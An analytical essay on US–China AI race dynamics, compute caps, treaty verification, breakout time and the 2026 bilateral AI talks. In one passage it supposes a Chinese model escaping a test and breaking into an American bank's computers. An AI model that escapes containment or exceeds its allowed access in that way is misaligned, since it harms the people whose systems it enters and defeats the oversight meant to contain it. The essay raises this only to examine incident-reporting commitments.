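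In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that the loudest believers in a decisive race are AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money. He thinks the race has no finish line, since rivals soon copy any breakthrough, and that using AI widely matters more than having the best model. Graylin spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, which may have shaped his view. He accepts that China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and he considers this an advantage for using AI widely.

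Some of his evidence is weak. He puts China's lag at two to three months, while CAISI measured about eight. He also writes that neither country's 2025 AI plan mentions the other, but the American plan compares the two countries' grids.

Graylin thinks commercial AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, so changing its beliefs about the other would not change its choice. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a stag feeds each hunter for four weeks and a hare feeds one hunter for one week. If a hunter thinks the other will help with probability p, going for the stag yields 4p weeks of food on average, so it is worth trying only if p is above one quarter. Talk of an inevitable race could push p below that level, so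 that both sides compete even though both would gain more by cooperating.

The argument depends on whether AI resembles a stag hunt. Graylin treats superintelligence as the stag and describes the United States as chasing it alone, but he doesn't explain why building it would take both countries. He also concedes that military competition is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can still be worthwhile.

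If the alarm about the electron gap is right, American companies should have growing numbers of chips waiting for electricity once spare grid capacity runs out, which SemiAnalysis expects by 2027. China should also quickly gain a larger share of the world's computing power whenever it gets more chips. If the alarm is mainly lobbying, companies should sound calmer about electricity supply when they talk to investors than to officials, and should keep asking for tax breaks and lighter AI rules even where grid connections are no longer scarce.

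To show that talk of a race creates one, we would need evidence about decisions, such as internal records showing that a developer shortened its safety tests, or a government relaxed its rules, because of the reported gap. China's power buildout is a poor example, because it began with the shortages of 2021 and 2022. It is less clear whether such talk influenced China's policy on power for AI. According to Global Times' *The end of AI is electricity* (2026), the government's annual work report in March 2026 called for coordinated development of computing and electricity for the first time. This came after months of American statements about China's advantage, but China had been moving data centres towards its western power plants since 2022.

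## Limits on AI between states that build at different speeds

Governments that fear a race could agree to limit it, for example by capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Unequal building speed makes such an agreement harder to keep, because a state that can connect data centres quickly could break the limits quickly. Whether this defeats the agreement depends mostly on how many spare chips that state has.

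### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

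A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so skimping on safety can easily decide who wins.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it also adds a risk of ε in the one race out of n that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n. What teams know changes the result:

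- If nobody knows any capabilities, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Safety stops at 1 in each case. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
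|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a wider range of capability reduce the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. The danger is lowest when teams have no information. Full information is worse than private information in the second row but better in the third, where the teams are less hostile. Nobody can measure μ or e for real AI developers, so these percentages show only the direction of each effect.

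In this model, building speed would matter through its effect on capability. If the leader builds faster than its rival, its lead grows and it can be more cautious. If the rival builds faster, the lead shrinks and both have more reason to neglect safety. By this logic, China's rapid construction of power plants would be most dangerous if it let China draw level with the United States. China's shortage of chips has so far prevented this.

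### What rivals know about each other

The best score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore give the weaker of two states some chance of winning. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

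The number m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88 percent chance when m = 10. States gain more from cutting corners when the race is more decisive, so risk generally rises with m.

When rivals reveal their capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, secrecy becomes safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

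They illustrate this with past races. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik when the United States was close behind, and a space race followed. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. During the "missile gap", the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in missiles and built up its forces. The cases fit the model well, but a few examples that the researchers chose themselves are a weak test of it.

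Inspections under an AI agreement could have a drawback. By counting chips, inspectors would also show each side how close the other is. This would be reassuring while the agreement lasted, but if it collapsed when the two sides were nearly level, both would know that a small advantage could decide the race.

### Promises a growing state cannot make

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful bargain would leave both better off. One of his answers is a commitment problem, which can prevent agreement even between states that know everything about each other. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no higher authority will hold it to the promise.

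Suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 unit a year. Each year counts 10 percent less than the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10 units. The rising state would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war now and a 70 percent chance from next year. The winner would take the whole benefit from then on. Fighting would subtract 2 units from the declining state's payoff.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 units. If it waits a year, a war would bring it only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 unit, so the rising state can then offer it just 10 percent a year, which is worth the same. Even if the rising state gives up its whole share in the first year, the declining state gets only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units by waiting. It therefore attacks, although a permanent equal split would have given each side 5 units, more than either can expect from war.

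In general, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight of next year relative to this one (0.9 in the example). Neither side has to be greedy or misinformed. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, more than a later attack. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power.

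A cap on AI could fail in the same way without any war. A government that expects its rival to build much faster after the cap ends, or after the rival breaks it, may prefer to keep racing while it is still ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that a government seems more likely to refuse to sign or to leave early.

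Fearon also points to a partial solution, which is for the rising state to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. The state can gain from this because it removes its rival's reason to act early. European powers sometimes did this by allowing each other compensating gains in territory. A state that builds quickly could similarly agree not to keep spare chips, which would make its speed much less threatening.

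### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party to an agreement would need to decisively exceed the agreement's limits after deciding to break them. An agreement is fairly stable if others can detect the attempt and respond before it succeeds.

In this invented example, two states each have half a million AI chips in storage, which would need about a gigawatt of power. One can connect a gigawatt in 6 months and the other in 24. Other countries need 9 months to notice and respond. In the last column, the states have no stored chips and would need 18 months to make or buy them while they built the site.

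| | Time to connect a gigawatt | Breakout time with stored chips | Breakout time without stored chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast builder | 6 months | 6 months (3 months before the response) | 18 months (9 months after it) |
| Slow builder | 24 months | 24 months (15 months after the response) | 24 months (15 months after it) |

The state that builds power faster can break out of the limits quickly only if it already has the chips. Without them, neither state can, because breakout takes as long as the slower of two tasks, getting chips and getting power. A limit on stored chips could therefore make unequal building speed tolerable without slowing either state's construction of power plants.

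The illustration leaves out training time, which could be short. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit they propose for a training run. Half a million chips like those at Abilene could do a thousand times as much in about nine days, if they worked together as efficiently as a small cluster. Failed runs and experiments would make a real project take longer, and if they took more than three months, even the fast builder would be too late.

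Private companies might build faster than states that direct their industry. xAI opened its first large data centre in about four months, much faster than Huawei built Horinger. A company with stored chips and its own gas turbines could quickly break out of the limits, even in a country whose grid is very slow to supply new power.

Chips that are already running are a bigger problem, since a state can divert them to a forbidden training run without building anything. The United States has far more of these chips than any other country, so it could probably break out of an agreement fastest this way. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to worry more about American data centres than American negotiators do about Chinese power plants.

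An agreement would therefore have to count:

- chips in storage or in transit, including spare and supposedly broken ones
- chips already running, along with what they are doing
- the yearly output of chip and memory factories, and any stockpiles of memory
- data halls that have power but no chips

It would also need an estimate of how long detection and response take. Counting power plants would add little, because the gigawatt in the illustration would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variations in China's electricity demand.

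A ban on stored chips would in one respect be harder on states that build slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that companies may increasingly have to commit to chip deliveries in advance, so a delayed grid connection could leave chips in a warehouse. An American company waiting for a transformer might then appear to be preparing to break out of the agreement. The agreement could let such companies store their chips under seal, with inspectors checking that the chips stay there.

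### A treaty or a threat

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some models near the frontier in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

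The treaty would give each country 120 days to bring every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Each country would update its register of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty, and each member could veto changes.

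Several provisions address breakout. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed at a declared site. Discarded chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The council could cap annual chip production to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. Selling chip-making machines would require the whole council's consent, because a factory adds to a country's strength for much longer than a shipment of chips does.

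Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, but this shortens breakout time and makes the treaty depend much more on inspections. They also accept that the treaty would require the United States to give up its lead, could expose secrets and had no political support when they wrote it.

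*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a similar ban above an agreed amount of computing power. The ban would come with emergency plans, new communication channels, protection for whistleblowers and talks on an agency to enforce it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested relying on deterrence. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating others through AI, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run. If those failed, it could openly attack cooling systems or power supplies, or even bomb the data centre. Knowing this, governments would hesitate to bid for dominance. To make this deterrence more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states agree on its rules in advance and keep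 data centres away from cities.

Deterrence doesn't require states to trust each other's promises, and a cyberattack could come much sooner than the nine months in the illustration. But the attacker has to find the project and correctly judge it to be a bid for dominance, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial growth. A mistake could start the kind of war that Fearon's model describes.

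Building speed also helps a state recover from an attack. A country with spare transformers and its own transformer factories could restore a damaged site much sooner than one that has to wait years for replacements. It could also build several sites, so that no single attack would stop the project. The Emirates plan to spread out their AI campus and put some of it inside mountains in response to Iran, but the same measures would protect a forbidden project equally well.

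### Finding chips and checking their use

AI chips are easiest to monitor when they are new, because few companies can make them. Their large amount of stacked memory also makes them easy to tell from phone chips. As China's production grows, inspectors will need access to SMIC, CXMT and their suppliers too.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily locate a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 8 megawatts at Abilene's efficiency and about 21 at Horinger's. An ordinary factory can draw as much, so electricity records alone would not identify such a site. Inspectors would also need sales records, satellite images of cooling equipment, and interviews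 with the technicians who build data centres.

On-site power makes grid records even less useful, because a data centre with its own gas engines may barely appear in them. But it still needs fuel deliveries and gives off heat, which outsiders may be able to see. In a country where the state owns the grid, inspectors would also have to consider whether the utility had falsified its records.

At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, such as running an existing model. They could measure power use, heat and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. The treaty could also require slow connections between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs more than running existing models. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to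 switch the chips off.

The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, but data centres would be harder to monitor. A state that cheats on nuclear limits has to produce or divert physical material, while a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work just by changing its software. Monitoring devices inside the chips would help, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions strong enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

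Research is the hardest part to monitor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs half a million chips today would need about 19,000 in three years. Those chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, which even a slow-building state could probably get at an existing industrial site. Its rival's faster construction would then hardly matter, and both states would be much harder to catch breaking the limits.

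The MIRI treaty would therefore also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including resident auditors, AI systems that review a company's code, and rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. The main obstacle it describes is small-scale research. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters of that size.

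Larger experiments are easier to detect, and developers need them because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one. Few people can do frontier research, probably tens of thousands, which also helps. But AI systems are taking over more of this work, and a government could copy those systems far more easily than it could recruit secret researchers. A research ban would probably slow progress rather than stop it, so negotiators would have to lower the permitted number of chips over time.

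### Orders, laws and compliance

A government that owns the utilities and banks can enforce a limit on AI quickly. China could tell its grid companies to disconnect a data centre and its banks to stop lending to the owner. But Beijing would first have to learn that an undeclared site exists, and provincial officials, who compete for investment, may prefer not to report it. Foreign governments could mistake poor control for cheating, as American officials did when Japanese companies were slow to cut output after the 1986 chip agreement.

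Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a secretive government has exempted itself from the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that some of this work took place in closed cities that most maps left out. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect similar habits, such as punishing dissent and hiding bad news, to make AI accidents more likely under authoritarian governments.

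In the United States, the president cannot simply order private companies to obey a treaty's limits. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An AI treaty would probably need similar legislation. If the government had to move chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that it could use its power to take private property for public purposes, but it would have to compensate the owners. The companies could keep their large data centres under supervision, but they could still challenge the rules in court, lobby to weaken them or try to move work abroad.

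American companies, however, are easier to watch than Chinese ones. They report to investors, apply for public permits and face journalists and lawsuits, and their employees can speak out at less risk. But the United States kept the Manhattan Project secret during the Second World War, and a military AI project might be equally hard to see in either country.

These differences would affect what each side wanted from an agreement. The United States would need intrusive inspections because it could learn less about China by other means. China would want assurance that Congress, the courts or the next president would not undo the deal. Both problems arose under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, then withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

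An agreement could address both a sudden American withdrawal and a secret Chinese project by limiting how much either side would gain from breaking it. If neither country had unmonitored chips, either move would take longer to become dangerous. China's ability to build quickly would still matter, but mostly after its rivals had had time to respond.

### Does a clear lead make the race safer?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a close race pressures democracies to cut corners on safety, and that a clear democratic lead would reduce this pressure. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this argument when everyone's capabilities are public, because the leader's safety level, Δ/e, then rises with its lead.

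But the same formula supports the reply that pursuing a lead adds to the pressure. Suppose a country has a lead of 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, so it takes full precautions. It then restricts its rival's chips and builds as fast as it can. If its lead grows to 0.6 but enmity rises to 1, its safety level falls from 1 to 0.6. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want a shift in relative progress, not a faster buildout overall. But their main advice to democracies is to approve and connect data centres faster, which Beijing would have trouble telling apart from a general speed-up.

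The side that is behind can also cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard avoids using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result by Stafford and others that a larger gap lowers risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, democracies racing against them become less careful too. They support that assumption with evidence that democracies try harder to avoid military casualties, which may not carry over to AI.

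A lead is most useful for safety if the leader is willing to slow down and let it shrink. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That would be enough time for more testing, but not for the decades-long halt they think may be necessary.

A national lead also doesn't give any one company a lead. The best American developers compete mainly with each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on its distance from the second team, wherever that team is based. If the two strongest teams are both American and nearly level, holding China further back doesn't reduce the competitive pressure between them. To reduce that pressure, the US government would have to limit its own companies, whether or not it had an agreement with China.

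## US–China talks on AI in 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI safety, which had stopped after a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Their published results set no limits on chips or training runs. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

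### The September agreement

Analysts expected little from the Washington summit. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, saw little hope of a deal. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought neither country was ready to slow down but the two still had plenty to discuss.

Officials prepared the main result before the presidents met. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before. At those talks in New York, the two sides also discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News).

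The US and China held their AI exchanges during trade consultations, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes, and the teams that negotiated tariffs also handled AI. Two weeks earlier, Thorbecke (2026) had argued in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that safety talks should instead be kept separate from the economic contest, so that neither side could use the risks as leverage.

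The two governments published almost identical commitments. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, the next exchange is due "by" November. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

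Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American bank's computers, the published texts would not require Beijing to warn Washington before the bank noticed, or to answer questions afterwards by any deadline.

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as intending to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main safeguard. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

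### Shenzhen and military AI

On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum safeguards for AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global AI rules, arguing that regulation could hamper innovation. These positions are compatible if Trump had only a bilateral arrangement in mind.

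The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It includes no response from Trump and does not mention whether the new AI dialogue had held its November exchange.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major military operation should start without a human. If an officer approved an attack by a thousand drones and software then chose each target, the attack would satisfy the second statement but probably not the first.

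Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the reported agreement would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their own accounts. The commitment Bessent described would cover many more weapons, but so far the evidence for it is one American official's description.

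### Chips, rare earths and AI technology

Industrial capacity affected the bargaining mainly through goods that one country makes and the other needs. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, wind turbines and chip-making machines. It built this industry over decades with state support and used it to win a concession in 2025.

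In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, affecting thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths. When Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of October, the United States delayed the ownership rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

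The two governments described China's side of the deal differently. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China's commerce ministry announced only that it would suspend the October controls for a year, and it kept a licensing system dating from April 2025. Both countries could therefore bring their restrictions back quickly.

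The United States and China extended their truce at the September 2026 summit, but only to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Negotiators will therefore have to discuss chips and minerals again almost immediately.

| Item | Who can withhold it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | United States | Chinese customers can buy chips up to the H200 with a licence |
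| Rented chips outside China | United States | New restrictions announced on 16 November |
| Rare earths | China | October 2025 controls suspended under the truce |
| Unpublished AI technology | China | Draft controls on 23 technologies |

American chips have been less useful as a bargaining offer than one might expect. Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's efforts to build its own chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk had estimated that such rentals supplied more than a third of Chinese companies' computing power. With so few H200 orders, the new restrictions could easily hurt China more than permission to buy the H200 helps it.

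American policy is also hard for Beijing to predict. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) describes divisions in Trump's cabinet over advanced chips reaching China. Bessent had earlier said he disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the restrictions, but he played down the disagreement after the summit.

China is preparing similar controls on AI itself. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that a company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler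 licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft also gives Beijing something new to offer or withhold in talks, though probably not much. China's leading companies have published many of their best models, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The controls would be more useful for stopping a Chinese company from selling unpublished methods to a foreign buyer.

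Chinese electricity does not appear in China's list of September results or in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen. A government can put pressure on another country by stopping shipments of magnets, but not by withholding electricity that serves its own cities. Electricity affects these negotiations only indirectly, by helping China use less efficient chips and so do without American ones.

### China's proposals for global rules

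Xi's phrase about human control appeared before the summits, in the Global AI Governance Initiative that China announced in October 2023. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that hinder other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to American export controls. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, which the United States also supported, on helping poorer countries develop AI.

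A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China's accompanying action plan calls for safety measures, such as risk testing and shared standards, and for faster construction of clean power, computing centres and data centres around the world. The plan would do more to limit attempts to keep AI from other countries than to limit how powerful AI becomes.

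These ideas suit China's interests, since its companies sell power equipment and offer open models. They also appeal to countries that fear dependence on a few American firms. But they are hard to reconcile with a limit on computing power. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. China has some reason to be suspicious of limits that the United States proposes for safety, because the United States has already restricted its access to chips on national security grounds.

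Chinese attitudes to AI safety may be changing. Thorbecke argued on 1 December, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

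In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

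The letter's signatories asked for an international effort, which makes sense only if other governments, including China's, might eventually take part. Amodei's plan for legislation covering American companies could start without Beijing's agreement, but it depends on the United States being far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that denying China chips would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully.

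CAISI estimates that the United States leads China by eight months, which gives a rough idea of how much time is available. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days while Chinese companies carried on as before, three waits would use up the lead. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because other research could continue during the wait and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy. Still, a plan like this cannot provide many long delays unless China slows down too.

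Anthropic has taken some steps alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Competitors can keep working, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

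David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means an industry shaping rules to serve itself. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and legal staff more easily than a new company trying to catch up. Support from other large developers doesn't remove the suspicion. However, a mandatory wait and a government veto over training would restrict the leading companies most, and small firms would avoid most of the law's costs if it applied only to the most capable models. Whether the plan would protect Anthropic from competition therefore depends largely on where Congress set the capability threshold.

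### Building speed as a reason to refuse limits

No official quoted in accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings cited the other country's speed in building power plants or data centres as a reason to refuse limits. Trump talked about innovation. Berkowitz notes that Trump has also described beating China as what matters most in the AI race, a broader argument about competition.

Bessent came closest to linking the race with safety. He told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But in the same interview he said China was probably "many years behind" in chips, and he did not suggest that its construction was about to end the American lead.

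The public record gives little support to the idea that unequal building speed is what prevents a US–China agreement on AI, though officials may be franker in private. When American officials compared the two countries' power grids in 2025, they were arguing for faster permits and lighter domestic rules, not rejecting a treaty that China had offered. Yuyuan Tantian's warning was about containment, which China has experienced mainly through chip controls. Disagreement over chips and a general reluctance to regulate do more to explain the lack of an agreement.

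### Which agreements look attainable

An incident channel is the most attainable agreement, because both governments have already announced it in nearly the same words. It costs little, needs no inspections and doesn't limit how much either side can build. Getting someone to answer is harder. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore stress that the two sides need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Named contacts, a list of reportable incidents and a successful test call would be better evidence of progress than another announcement.

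A written statement on human control of weapons also looks possible. Biden and Xi agreed to one on nuclear weapons, and both current leaders have at least been reported as supporting the principle. A statement would not require either country to give up chips or reveal how many it has. But it would be weak, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person made a decision or just approved what the software recommended. The Miami summit will be an early test of whether the two governments will put Bessent's claim into a text that both publish.

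Caps on computing power looked unattainable in late 2026. Trump rejected global rules, China's plan called for more computing centres, and the United States was tightening chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The two countries would also disagree about how high to set national caps. Freezing each country's total computing power would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one, which China would be very unlikely to accept. Equal caps would force the United States to give up most of its chips or let China build many more.

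A cap on individual training runs would treat the two countries more evenly, but it would require inspections of data centres, which the September agreement does not provide for. Sharing warnings about dangerous capabilities might be a more realistic next step, since the New York talks already touched on it. Each government would still have to reveal something about what its companies' best models can do.
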